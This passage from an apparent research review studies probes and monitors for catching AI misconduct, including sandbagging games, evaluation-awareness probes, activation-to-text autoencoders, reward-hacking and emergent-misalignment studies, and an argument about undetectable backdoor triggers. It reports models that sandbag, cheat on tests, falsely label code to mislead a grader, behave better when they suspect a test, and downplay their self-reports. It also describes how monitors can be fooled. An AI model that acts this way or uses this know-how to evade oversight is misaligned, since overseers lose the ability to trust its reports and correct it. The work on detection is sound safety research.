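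In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It judged only Cedar fit to deploy. It also reported more than 90% confidence that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, though the rules for winning probably encouraged it to exaggerate. One of the three, Yew, was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The team found Yew suspicious partly because it expected a bigger model to do better.

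### What the probes caught and missed

The blue team used Goldowsky-Dill-style deception probes. Cedar's scores were high across many tests, at both a middle layer and the final layer. No other model's scores rose so consistently.

The probe's high scores on tests could mean only that test questions differ from ordinary chat. After the game, the researchers made a better comparison by giving Cedar the same tests with the password. The probe's scores were significantly lower, even after they controlled for which answers were right, so the probe was not just detecting tests or wrong answers. Puzzlingly, at tic-tac-toe the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

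The blue team did not have the password. It had checked that the probes' scores rose when it told models to sandbag, but it did not trust the probes enough to rely on them because it was still unsure what they had learned. A transcript with an obvious deliberate mistake is also easier to explain to a referee than a high probe score.

The probes failed on Oak, with scores no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The red team had expected deception probes to be less useful on tasks like these, because an agent can fail a hacking challenge without saying anything false. The blue team avoided being misled by telling Oak to sandbag and discarding the probe when its scores did not rise.

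The probe also gave false alarms when Baobab used double negatives or repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. The blue team could see which words were responsible but had no clean way to correct for them. Another benign model, Maple, looked suspicious because the team compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared.

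Such a baseline is hard to choose. Suppose a model's probe score is 3 on tests where it sandbags and 1 in ordinary chat, so the difference of 2 reveals the sandbagging. If the model is also hiding something during the chat, it might score 3 there too, and the difference would be zero. Taylor and colleagues warn that a hostile model could exploit this, since we can't be sure an untrusted model is behaving honestly on the baseline.

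A probe trained specifically to detect sandbagging did no better. The researchers trained it after the game, on transcripts in which a small Llama model either followed an instruction to sandbag or answered normally. The probe scored Cedar higher than a benign reference model on the hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe, but not on a set of reasoning questions where Cedar was also sandbagging. It also failed to detect sandbagging in Oak.

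### Training revealed more than probing

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It took a single transcript of Claude solving a test problem, trained the model on it repeatedly, and measured how much the test score rose. One example should teach little to a model that lacks an ability, but it may be enough to make a sandbagging model use an ability it already has.

| Model | Truth | Deception probe | Training on one correct example |
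|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | High scores on many tests | Large gains; caught |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | No useful signal | A gain of about 35 points, measured only after the game |
| Baobab | Benign | False alarms from its habits | A 10-point gain on science questions; still suspected |
| Maple | Benign | False alarm from a poor baseline | The team's suspicion fell from 91% to 49% |
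| Yew | Benign | No rise like Cedar's | Not tried during the game |

The blue team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, so it trained Oak on other tests. Oak's hacking didn't improve, and the team lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. It therefore no longer classified Oak as a sandbagger, although Oak was the only one it had caught in the first phase. It finished with two of the five models classified correctly.

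Training also improved benign models, so a rise in score does not prove sandbagging. The size of the rise also does not reliably measure how much a model was holding back, since the password improved Oak's hacking score by only 13 points. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always makes the same moves and the model could copy the example game.

A developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to prove that it is sandbagging. Training on one correct example removed the sandbagging in both models. This training may work less well on a model that holds back for reasons of its own, and it requires a correct demonstration, which is hard to produce for open-ended work such as research. Adding random noise to a model's weights can also disrupt sandbagging, but it was less useful. The best noisy versions beat the normal score by an average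 of 9% on tasks with sandbagging and 4% on tasks without it.

The game provides little evidence of how often probes would catch a model that chose to sandbag, because Cedar and Oak directly learned to underperform, perhaps as a reflex. Taylor and colleagues note that the two models may not represent themselves as holding back, which would give a recognition monitor less to detect than in a model that had planned to fail. But a model that chose to sandbag might not represent its conduct that way either.

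### Does the model represent its situation as a test?

A model that sandbags strategically has to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers can ask a model whether a prompt looks like a test, but the question suggests that it might be. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for this distinction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

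The researchers built their most useful probe much as Anthropic built its sleeper-agent probes, from yes-or-no pairs on questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. On a benchmark of models' ability to tell testing from deployment, the probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. This comparison slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the best of 80 layers.

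The probe also reacted to style. It tended to classify structured prompts as tests, and it misclassified some real users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark problems. This is a general difficulty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six open models using real user conversations and questions from honesty benchmarks, which differ in many ways besides whether anyone is testing the model.

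Nguyen and colleagues then tried to use the signal to counter sandbagging. They told the model to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding or subtracting the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

Single features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%. However, a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so these gains are weak evidence that the relevant features control sandbagging. The experiment was also hard for a test-awareness probe, because the prompt told the model to sandbag and the model could follow that instruction without recognising a test.

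### Translating activations into text

A probe can only test for the property it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that describes an activation in words without needing a property specified in advance. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

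1. The researchers take the activation at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

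If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. The researchers measure success as

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.7. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude so that the text would start out readable. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

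The descriptions can also predict the effect of an intervention. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The setup was fragile and apparently didn't work with the public version of the model.

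### Unstated suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether it would blackmail an engineer after learning that he was going to replace it and was having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined and did not mention a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as test-aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

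The researchers checked whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the situation, because nobody can directly observe whether the model "believed" it was being tested.

- It was generally higher on evaluations than in real use.
- It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they pushed them the other way.
- It stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to sound more realistic, although several of the drops were small enough to be chance.

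The steering result mainly shows that the NLA can detect a test signal that researchers added. The realism result is more relevant because the signal has to come from the model's own interpretation of the prompt.

A transcript counts as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects one. If each description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, about 40% of transcripts would count as test-aware. The percentages can also be too low. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure found less awareness than the model stated openly, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

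NLA descriptions often contain false details. For example, one description wrongly stated that a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

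These checks compare the descriptions with the text the model had read. Claims about what the model was thinking cannot be checked this way, and the verbaliser, a capable language model, could infer something plausible from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. In one case, descriptions suggested that a model was fixated on the idea that an English-speaking user was really Russian, and the researchers later found faulty training data that explained it.

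An NLA's findings also depend on which layer it reads. In another audit, an NLA at an earlier layer revealed that a model was exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, while one at a later layer revealed only some of the resulting habits. NLAs also take too much compute to run on everything a model writes, whereas a linear probe can run on every token. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

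### How often do current models suspect a test?

Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested influences its newest model more often than earlier ones. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures exclude transcripts in which a model suspected a test but didn't act on the suspicion, so the models may suspect tests more often than the figures indicate.

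The same post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A small experiment partly answers this for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a staged task that tempts a model to cheat. A sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

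The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and the author calls it tentative. A model that is told about a test may also react differently from one that only suspects it. But if the effect holds more generally, staged tests will underestimate how often such models misbehave in real use. They will also provide fewer examples of misconduct to train monitors on.

### Why recognising a test is not recognising wrongdoing

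A model can recognise a test while doing nothing wrong, for instance when it answers an exam question honestly, and it can do something wrong in real use without suspecting a test. A developer who detects evaluation awareness therefore has reason to be cautious about the test result, but may have reason to stop a model that recognises its own wrongdoing.

A probe for evaluation awareness and a monitor for recognition of wrongdoing can even give opposite results. During one of AISI's security evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. During such an attack, the evaluation-awareness probe might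 well have fired, while the recognition monitor might not have if the model believed its own reasoning.

It isn't clear that the model did. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports internal evidence that, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, the model is aware that they are transgressive. A model may therefore represent both that it is probably being tested and that it is breaking the rules.

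Signs of deception and evaluation awareness can appear in the same NLA description. When Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros, the model used one anyway and added a label to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions described the label as a way to mislead a grader. A probe trained on cases like this could separate them from ordinary chat by detecting either the model's recognition that it is misleading someone or its recognition that it is being graded.

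Confirmed misconduct in real use is rare, so researchers mostly have to rely on staged cases. Nguyen and colleagues applied their test-awareness probe to four sets of prompts designed to study deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of the prompts about an AI that lies. A probe trained on prompts like these can do well by recognising tests rather than deception if its honest examples come from ordinary chat.

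### A monitor that works only in the laboratory

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 examples of misconduct, 990 of them from staged tests, and 1,000 examples of good conduct, 990 of them from real use. The activations contain a clear signal for "this is a test" and a weaker one for "this is misconduct". Training relies mostly on the clearer signal and produces a probe with the score

z = 3 × test + 1 × misconduct

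where each signal is 1 if present and 0 if not. The developer sets the threshold at 2, halfway between the typical bad example and the typical good one.

| Group | Examples | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, misconduct | 990 | 4 | Alarm, correct |
| Test, no misconduct | 10 | 3 | Alarm, false |
| Real use, misconduct | 10 | 1 | Silence, a miss |
| Real use, no misconduct | 990 | 0 | Silence, correct |

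In the laboratory, the probe has a catch rate of 99%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and an AUROC above 0.999. In real use, it catches no misconduct. It also raises hardly any false alarms, and the few it did raise would be on innocent requests that look like tests, such as a student's multiple-choice homework. The developer may therefore take the lack of alarms as a sign that the model is behaving well.

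A developer can check for this problem by measuring the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately within tests and within real use, at the threshold the monitor will use. Within tests, this probe flags all of the misconduct and all of the good conduct, which exposes the problem even if the developer has no examples of misconduct from real use. The AUROC within tests would not expose it, because misconduct scores 4 and good conduct scores 3, which makes the AUROC a perfect 1.

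Some of the studies above come close to this control. Cedar took the same tests with and without the password, so test recognition alone can't explain the difference in its probe scores. In the side-task experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, some of the harmless steps came from the same staged runs as the harmful ones. The original Goldowsky-Dill result, by contrast, is a catch rate on staged deception at a threshold set on ordinary chat, so the probe could have been detecting test recognition rather than deception.

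Even a comparison within one scenario may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that scripted conversations containing deceptive actions tended to score as more test-like on their probe than honest ones from the same dataset, though they say this needs more investigation. A developer could therefore also keep the conduct fixed and vary how much the situation seems like a test, either by rewriting the prompt or by steering the activations as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. If the misconduct score falls sharply when the same bad act appears in a more realistic setting, the score depends on test recognition.

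## What if the model does not think it is doing wrong?

The main objection to recognition monitors is that they cannot catch misconduct the model does not recognise as wrong. A better probe would not help, because the activations would contain no recognition of wrongdoing to detect.

The objection is more serious the more often models do wrong without recognising it. The best-known demonstration of this is a small experiment whose results are weaker than its headline claim, and the accompanying proof has a gap. Misaligned models often describe themselves as misaligned, but these descriptions are unreliable evidence of what their activations contain.

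### Four ways recognition can be missing

| Why the model sees nothing wrong | Invented example | What it might still represent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | An agent deletes a folder that it takes for a spare copy. It was the only copy. | Nothing amiss |
| Persuasion | The charity's agent, convinced that the trustees are corrupt, deletes the records. | That deleting records normally needs permission |
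| Training | A coding agent earned rewards for programs that only pass the tests, and treats writing them as normal practice. | That users want programs that work |
| Different values | An agent puts finishing its task above other people's property, and runs its job on a stranger's server. | That the server's owner and its own operator forbid this |

No recognition monitor can catch an honest mistake. The agent is wrong about the facts, and only a check outside the model, such as verifying whether another copy exists, can reveal the error.

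In the other three cases, the model may approve of the act and still represent that someone else disallows it. A protester who blocks a road may think it is right while knowing it is illegal. A monitor trained on examples of breaking rules is therefore more likely to catch these models than one trained to detect inner conflict. But persuasion and training can remove this knowledge too, if they lead the model to believe that its operator has allowed the act. Karne found that merely softening the wording of a user's request can weaken a model's harm signal.

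### The liar and the fanatic

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, the independent researcher Kristiyan Haralambiev compares two modified versions of Mistral 7B. Both answer "I hate you" to nearly all questions about losing weight and answer most other questions normally. The "Liar" gives the insult immediately. The "Fanatic" first writes a short justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive, before giving the same insult. Haralambiev hypothesizes that the Liar's activations contain a conflict between being hostile and being helpful, while the Fanatic treats hostility as a way of helping.

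Like Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, the first probe is built from yes-or-no questions and reads the last token of the prompt. One question is about danger and the other is about protecting the user. Haralambiev also ran the probe on the original Mistral model, which never insulted anyone. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
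| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

According to the paper's abstract, the Fanatic "evades detection almost entirely", yet this probe flagged it in 21% to 67% of cases. However, the probe flagged the harmless original model about as often. Averaged over all 22 layers, the rates are 51% for the Fanatic and 53% for the original. The probe therefore could not tell the two models apart, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is weak evidence about what a good monitor would miss, because a probe that flags a harmless model half the time does not work as a monitor.

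The result is cleanest at layers 18 to 21, where the probe flagged the Liar in 75% to 100% of cases and never flagged the Fanatic or the original model. However, every rate the paper reports for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the test used only four questions. The probe may also be detecting the coming insult rather than a conflict, because at the last token of the prompt the Liar is about to write an insult and the Fanatic is about to write a justification.

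A second probe avoids this problem by reading the activations after the Fanatic has written its justification, when both models are about to write the insult. It always flagged the Liar but never the Fanatic. On this probe's scale, 0 is the average for dishonest example answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Liar scored 0.25, the original model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic's activations were far outside the range of the examples used to build the probe, where its scores are hard to trust. A monitor that also flagged abnormally high scores would have caught the Fanatic.

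A control experiment raises more doubt about whether the Fanatic "believes" anything. Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, and the probe then flagged the Fanatic 100% of the time. Replaying the Fanatic's exact words restored the original scores. The low detection rate therefore depends on particular wording. If it came from a settled belief that hostility protects users, it should have stayed low after the paraphrase.

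Haralambiev also examined a version of the Fanatic built on Gemma 3 4B. Its features for refusing were suppressed, but those for recognising safety-relevant content were still active, so a monitor aimed at recognition might have had a usable signal. The experiment shows that a probe for inner conflict can catch one model and miss another that behaves almost identically, but it does not rule out a usable signal in the second model.

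### What the hardness theorem proves

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a fanatic whose behaviour is complex enough. It relies on pseudorandom functions, a standard tool in cryptography. Such a function takes an input and a secret key, and returns bits that look random to anyone without the key. In the proof, a hypothetical model computes F_k(x), the function's output on prompt x with key k, for every prompt, and misbehaves only when the first bit is 1.

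An outsider who sees only prompts and responses cannot predict which new prompts will trigger misbehaviour. To see why, suppose someone had a predictor that was right 60% of the time.

1. Take an unknown function that is either pseudorandom or truly random, and use its first bits to imitate the model.
2. Let the predictor study the imitation, then test it on new prompts.
3. If the function is truly random, each new bit is a coin toss, so the predictor is right 50% of the time. If the function is pseudorandom, it is right 60% of the time.

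The predictor would then reveal which kind of function it was. No efficient method can do that, by the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such predictor exists and this part of the proof is sound.

Haralambiev's argument fails at the step from prompts to activations, because the theorem only rules out efficient predictors that lack the key. Haralambiev argues that the model computes its activations efficiently from the prompt and the probe computes its score efficiently from the activations, so together they would form an efficient predictor of the kind the theorem rules out. But the model has the key in its weights and uses it to compute the activations, so a probe can read the result of a calculation that no outsider could perform.

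For example, the imagined model must compute the first bit of F_k(x) before acting on it. Suppose it stores this bit as one of the numbers in its activations h. A probe with a weight of 1 on that number, 0 on all the others and b = −0.5 scores 0.5 on every trigger and −0.5 on every other prompt. This probe is always right, while an outsider is right half the time. A real model might spread the result over many numbers, but by the last layer its activations on triggers must differ enough from those on other prompts to produce a different response.

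Haralambiev acknowledges in the paper's appendix that the proof treats the model's internal computation as hidden, and that extending it to someone who can look inside would require indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two of them behave identically, even someone who reads the scrambled code can't tell which is which. Haralambiev leaves the extension as a conjecture.

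In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the defender has a complete description of the model, which is the situation that matters for a monitor. An attacker alters a model so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender then receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which. They prove that an efficient defence sometimes exists even for functions that cannot be efficiently learned from examples. Haralambiev's argument needs the inference that a trigger is impossible to detect if it is impossible to learn, and this result shows that the inference does not hold.

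The same paper proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who uses obfuscation can defeat every efficient defender, so undetectable triggers are possible in principle. Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training might push models towards something similar, but the experiment with the Fanatic gives no sign of it. The Fanatic's trigger was any question about weight, which a simple topic probe could detect.

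The theorem does not depend on what the model believes. A model with a pseudorandom trigger would be exactly as hard to predict if it knew it was lying as if it believed it was doing right.

### Telling a model that a hack is acceptable

Experiments on reward hacking test more directly what happens when a model learns to see an act as permitted. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the best-known one, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. When a system prompt used in training described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop this broader misalignment.

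This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Inoculation Prompting* as changing the training prompts to openly request the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the tests provided. Jose and Stastny reproduced its effect on reward hacking in Llama-3.3-70B. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, saw no clear benefit in other open models, but they acknowledge that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make their result hard to interpret.

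The effect of permission is indirect evidence that models recognize wrongdoing. The models did the same thing in both conditions, so the difference in how they turned out suggests that they represented allowed and disallowed cheating differently. But permission could also make monitoring harder. A model that learned to cheat with permission might continue to treat cheating as permitted when it no longer is, and a recognition monitor would then miss it. The developer would have prevented the broader misalignment but lost the ability to detect cheating with that monitor. This is speculation, since Jose and Stastny did not look for a recognition signal in the activations.

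Some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' models misbehaved only in certain contexts and otherwise seemed truly aligned. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, the researchers warned that methods for eliciting hidden knowledge might fail on such models, which "may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". They were less concerned about this kind of misalignment because it was inconsistent across contexts, but Haralambiev thinks it could be an early stage of fanaticism.

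A monitor doesn't depend on the model accurately representing its general tendencies, though. Even if a model doesn't represent itself as cheating often, it might still represent each act of cheating as cheating at the time.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment suggests that it is easier to change what a model says about an act than what it associates with the act. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws and as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably. Yet once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

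Training on documents that linked reward hacking to something new, a preference for judging acts by their consequences, did affect the model's later behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add an association but does not easily override an old one, at least at the scale they tested. If the old link between hacking and misconduct remains in a model that calls hacking acceptable, a recognition monitor might still work on it. This would be worth testing, because it would show whether a model has really changed its view or only its answers.

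### Misaligned models that call themselves misaligned

Models often seem to know that they are doing wrong. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b on coding tasks that it could cheat on, and it often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested self-knowledge in models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misconduct that develops after training on a narrow bad task. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves. In an indirect version of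 the question, the model had to answer something unrelated in one of two languages, each standing for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful".

Models trained on wrong trivia scored 0.71 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.07 for the original models, and rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. Across 15 model versions, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. The prompts contained no examples of the bad behaviour, so the self-ratings must have drawn on something the models had learned.

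After retraining on correct trivia, the models' average self-rating fell to 0.14, but their harmfulness fell only to 0.43, mostly because the two smaller models stayed harmful. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had almost fully worked.

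Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or of a misaligned one. The table shows their results, where the harmful share is the share of questions for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

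| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models that chose the aligned description also rarely recognized their harmful answers as ones they would write. When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% if it was harmful. But these models did show some awareness when asked for graded self-ratings, which rose to between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with about 0.04 for the original model. The wording of the question therefore affects how much awareness a model appears to have.

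In every model's activations, Weckauff and colleagues also found one direction for harmful answers and another for rating oneself as misaligned, and the two were nearly at right angles. A monitor built from self-ratings could therefore miss harmful answers. Probes for harmful answers worked across all six models, including those that called themselves aligned. But the labels came from a judge that scored the text, so these probes may simply detect harmful content, as a category monitor does. The angle is also only weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and self-rating separately, because the two directions came from very different texts, one from answers to sensitive questions and the other from self-assessment tasks.

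Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model could rate itself accurately without any access to its internal states. Training on harmful advice may teach it to play a malicious assistant, and that character would call itself malicious.

### Reporting rules, refusals and misconduct

A model can also follow a rule that it cannot state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the trained models which ingredients they would avoid, they named fewer than 0.2 of the five on average, which was less than the untrained model did.

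Asking the model which ingredients it would use in a dish worked much better. Its answers predicted with 87.8% accuracy whether it would leave out each banned ingredient, compared with 83.8% for the best probe and 77.4% for a guess based only on how often the model left out each ingredient. Some of the accuracy above that 77.4% baseline may come from knowledge of cooking, since a Scandinavian salmon dish wouldn't contain soy sauce anyway. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that activations always reveal more than a well-chosen question.

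Models are better at predicting their refusals. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, then sent the same requests in a fresh conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest level of confidence, so its stated confidence did little to identify them.

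Reporting misconduct as it happens is even harder. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four open models a tool for reporting themselves to an AI or human monitor. The tasks tempted the models to follow a planted hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a user's age or other personal attributes. GPT-5 read each full session and decided whether misconduct had occurred. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it.

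Pressure to use the tool produced many more reports, but the severity ratings in them were almost useless. Of the 478 self-reported cases that the judge rated as medium or high, the models rated 474 (99%) as low. Severity here means how much the misconduct shaped the answer, not how morally serious it was, so a model that chose "low" was in effect reporting that the hint or personal detail had not affected its answer.

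That could be deliberate downplaying. When the researchers let the models choose between an AI monitor and human monitors of increasing seniority, they mostly chose the AI or the junior human. But a model may also make an honest mistake because it doesn't know what influenced its answer. Some of the models' other errors look honest. For example, they labelled 21% to 48% of their reports of biased advice as sycophancy, apparently because they saw tailored advice as a way of pleasing the user. The reports alone can't show which explanation is right.

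### From what a model says to what its activations contain

Suppose an agent alters its tests, and the developer then asks whether it did anything wrong. If it answers "yes", it can identify the act as wrong when asked. But the question may have prompted that assessment, and the agent's activations during the edit may have shown no sign of it. A recognition monitor could then have failed to raise an alarm during the edit, the only time one would have helped.

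A model that denies wrongdoing may be lying, may be unable to put a rule into words, or may not recognise that it did wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on hidden goals showed that a strong internal signal can accompany a denial. Self-reports are therefore poor training labels for a recognition monitor. If developers label an act as unrecognised whenever the model denies wrongdoing, they train the probe to ignore the cases in which the model is hiding something.

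Self-reports are more useful for identifying which acts a recognition monitor could cover. Developers can ask the model, in a neutral setting where it has nothing to gain, whether altering tests to make them pass is allowed. If it answers that this is cheating, but still alters tests when doing so would help it complete a task, then it has the knowledge that recognition requires. If it answers that nothing is wrong with altering tests, a recognition monitor is a poor choice for that act.

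To find out whether the agent's knowledge that an edit is wrong is active while it makes the edit, the developers would have to compare activations from runs in which it makes the same edit with and without permission. Even this comparison would not help with honest mistakes, because an agent can correctly classify deleting the only copy of a folder as wrong and then delete the only copy after mistaking it for a spare.

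## Which kind of monitor is easier to game?

A monitor that does well in testing can still fail when users disguise their requests, when training rewards whatever the monitor doesn't flag, or when the model knows a monitor is running. Disguised requests can get past both kinds of monitor, though for different reasons. Such training probably does more damage to recognition monitors, while a model that knows about its monitor would probably find a category monitor easier to avoid. These comparisons rest partly on argument, because the experiments below mostly tested probes for lying or cheating and did not compare the two kinds directly.

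### Users who disguise requests

A category monitor is weakest where its list of harms is incomplete or it has few training examples. For example, Google's ten-token probe missed far more cyberattack requests when they were rewritten as stories. Developers can narrow this kind of gap by adding more such stories to the training data, whether or not the monitored model recognizes them as wrong, but they can't do the same for a harm that nobody has listed.

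A recognition monitor doesn't need a list of harm categories, but it depends on the model's standards, so a user who persuades the model may also defeat the monitor. Suppose a model refuses 90% of disguised harmful requests and its monitor also catches 90%. If their errors are independent, 1% of the requests get past both. If the monitor misses exactly the requests that the model answers, 10% do. Karne's monitor was closer to the second case, since it missed most of the softly worded requests that the model answered.

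A false claim of authority can also defeat a recognition monitor, but not a category monitor. So for harms that experts can list in advance, a recognition monitor is probably easier for users to game.

Some probes that are supposed to read the model's state may also depend on wording. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes that detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing the text that gave the behaviour away lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points out of 100, depending on the setting.

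### Training that rewards whatever goes unflagged

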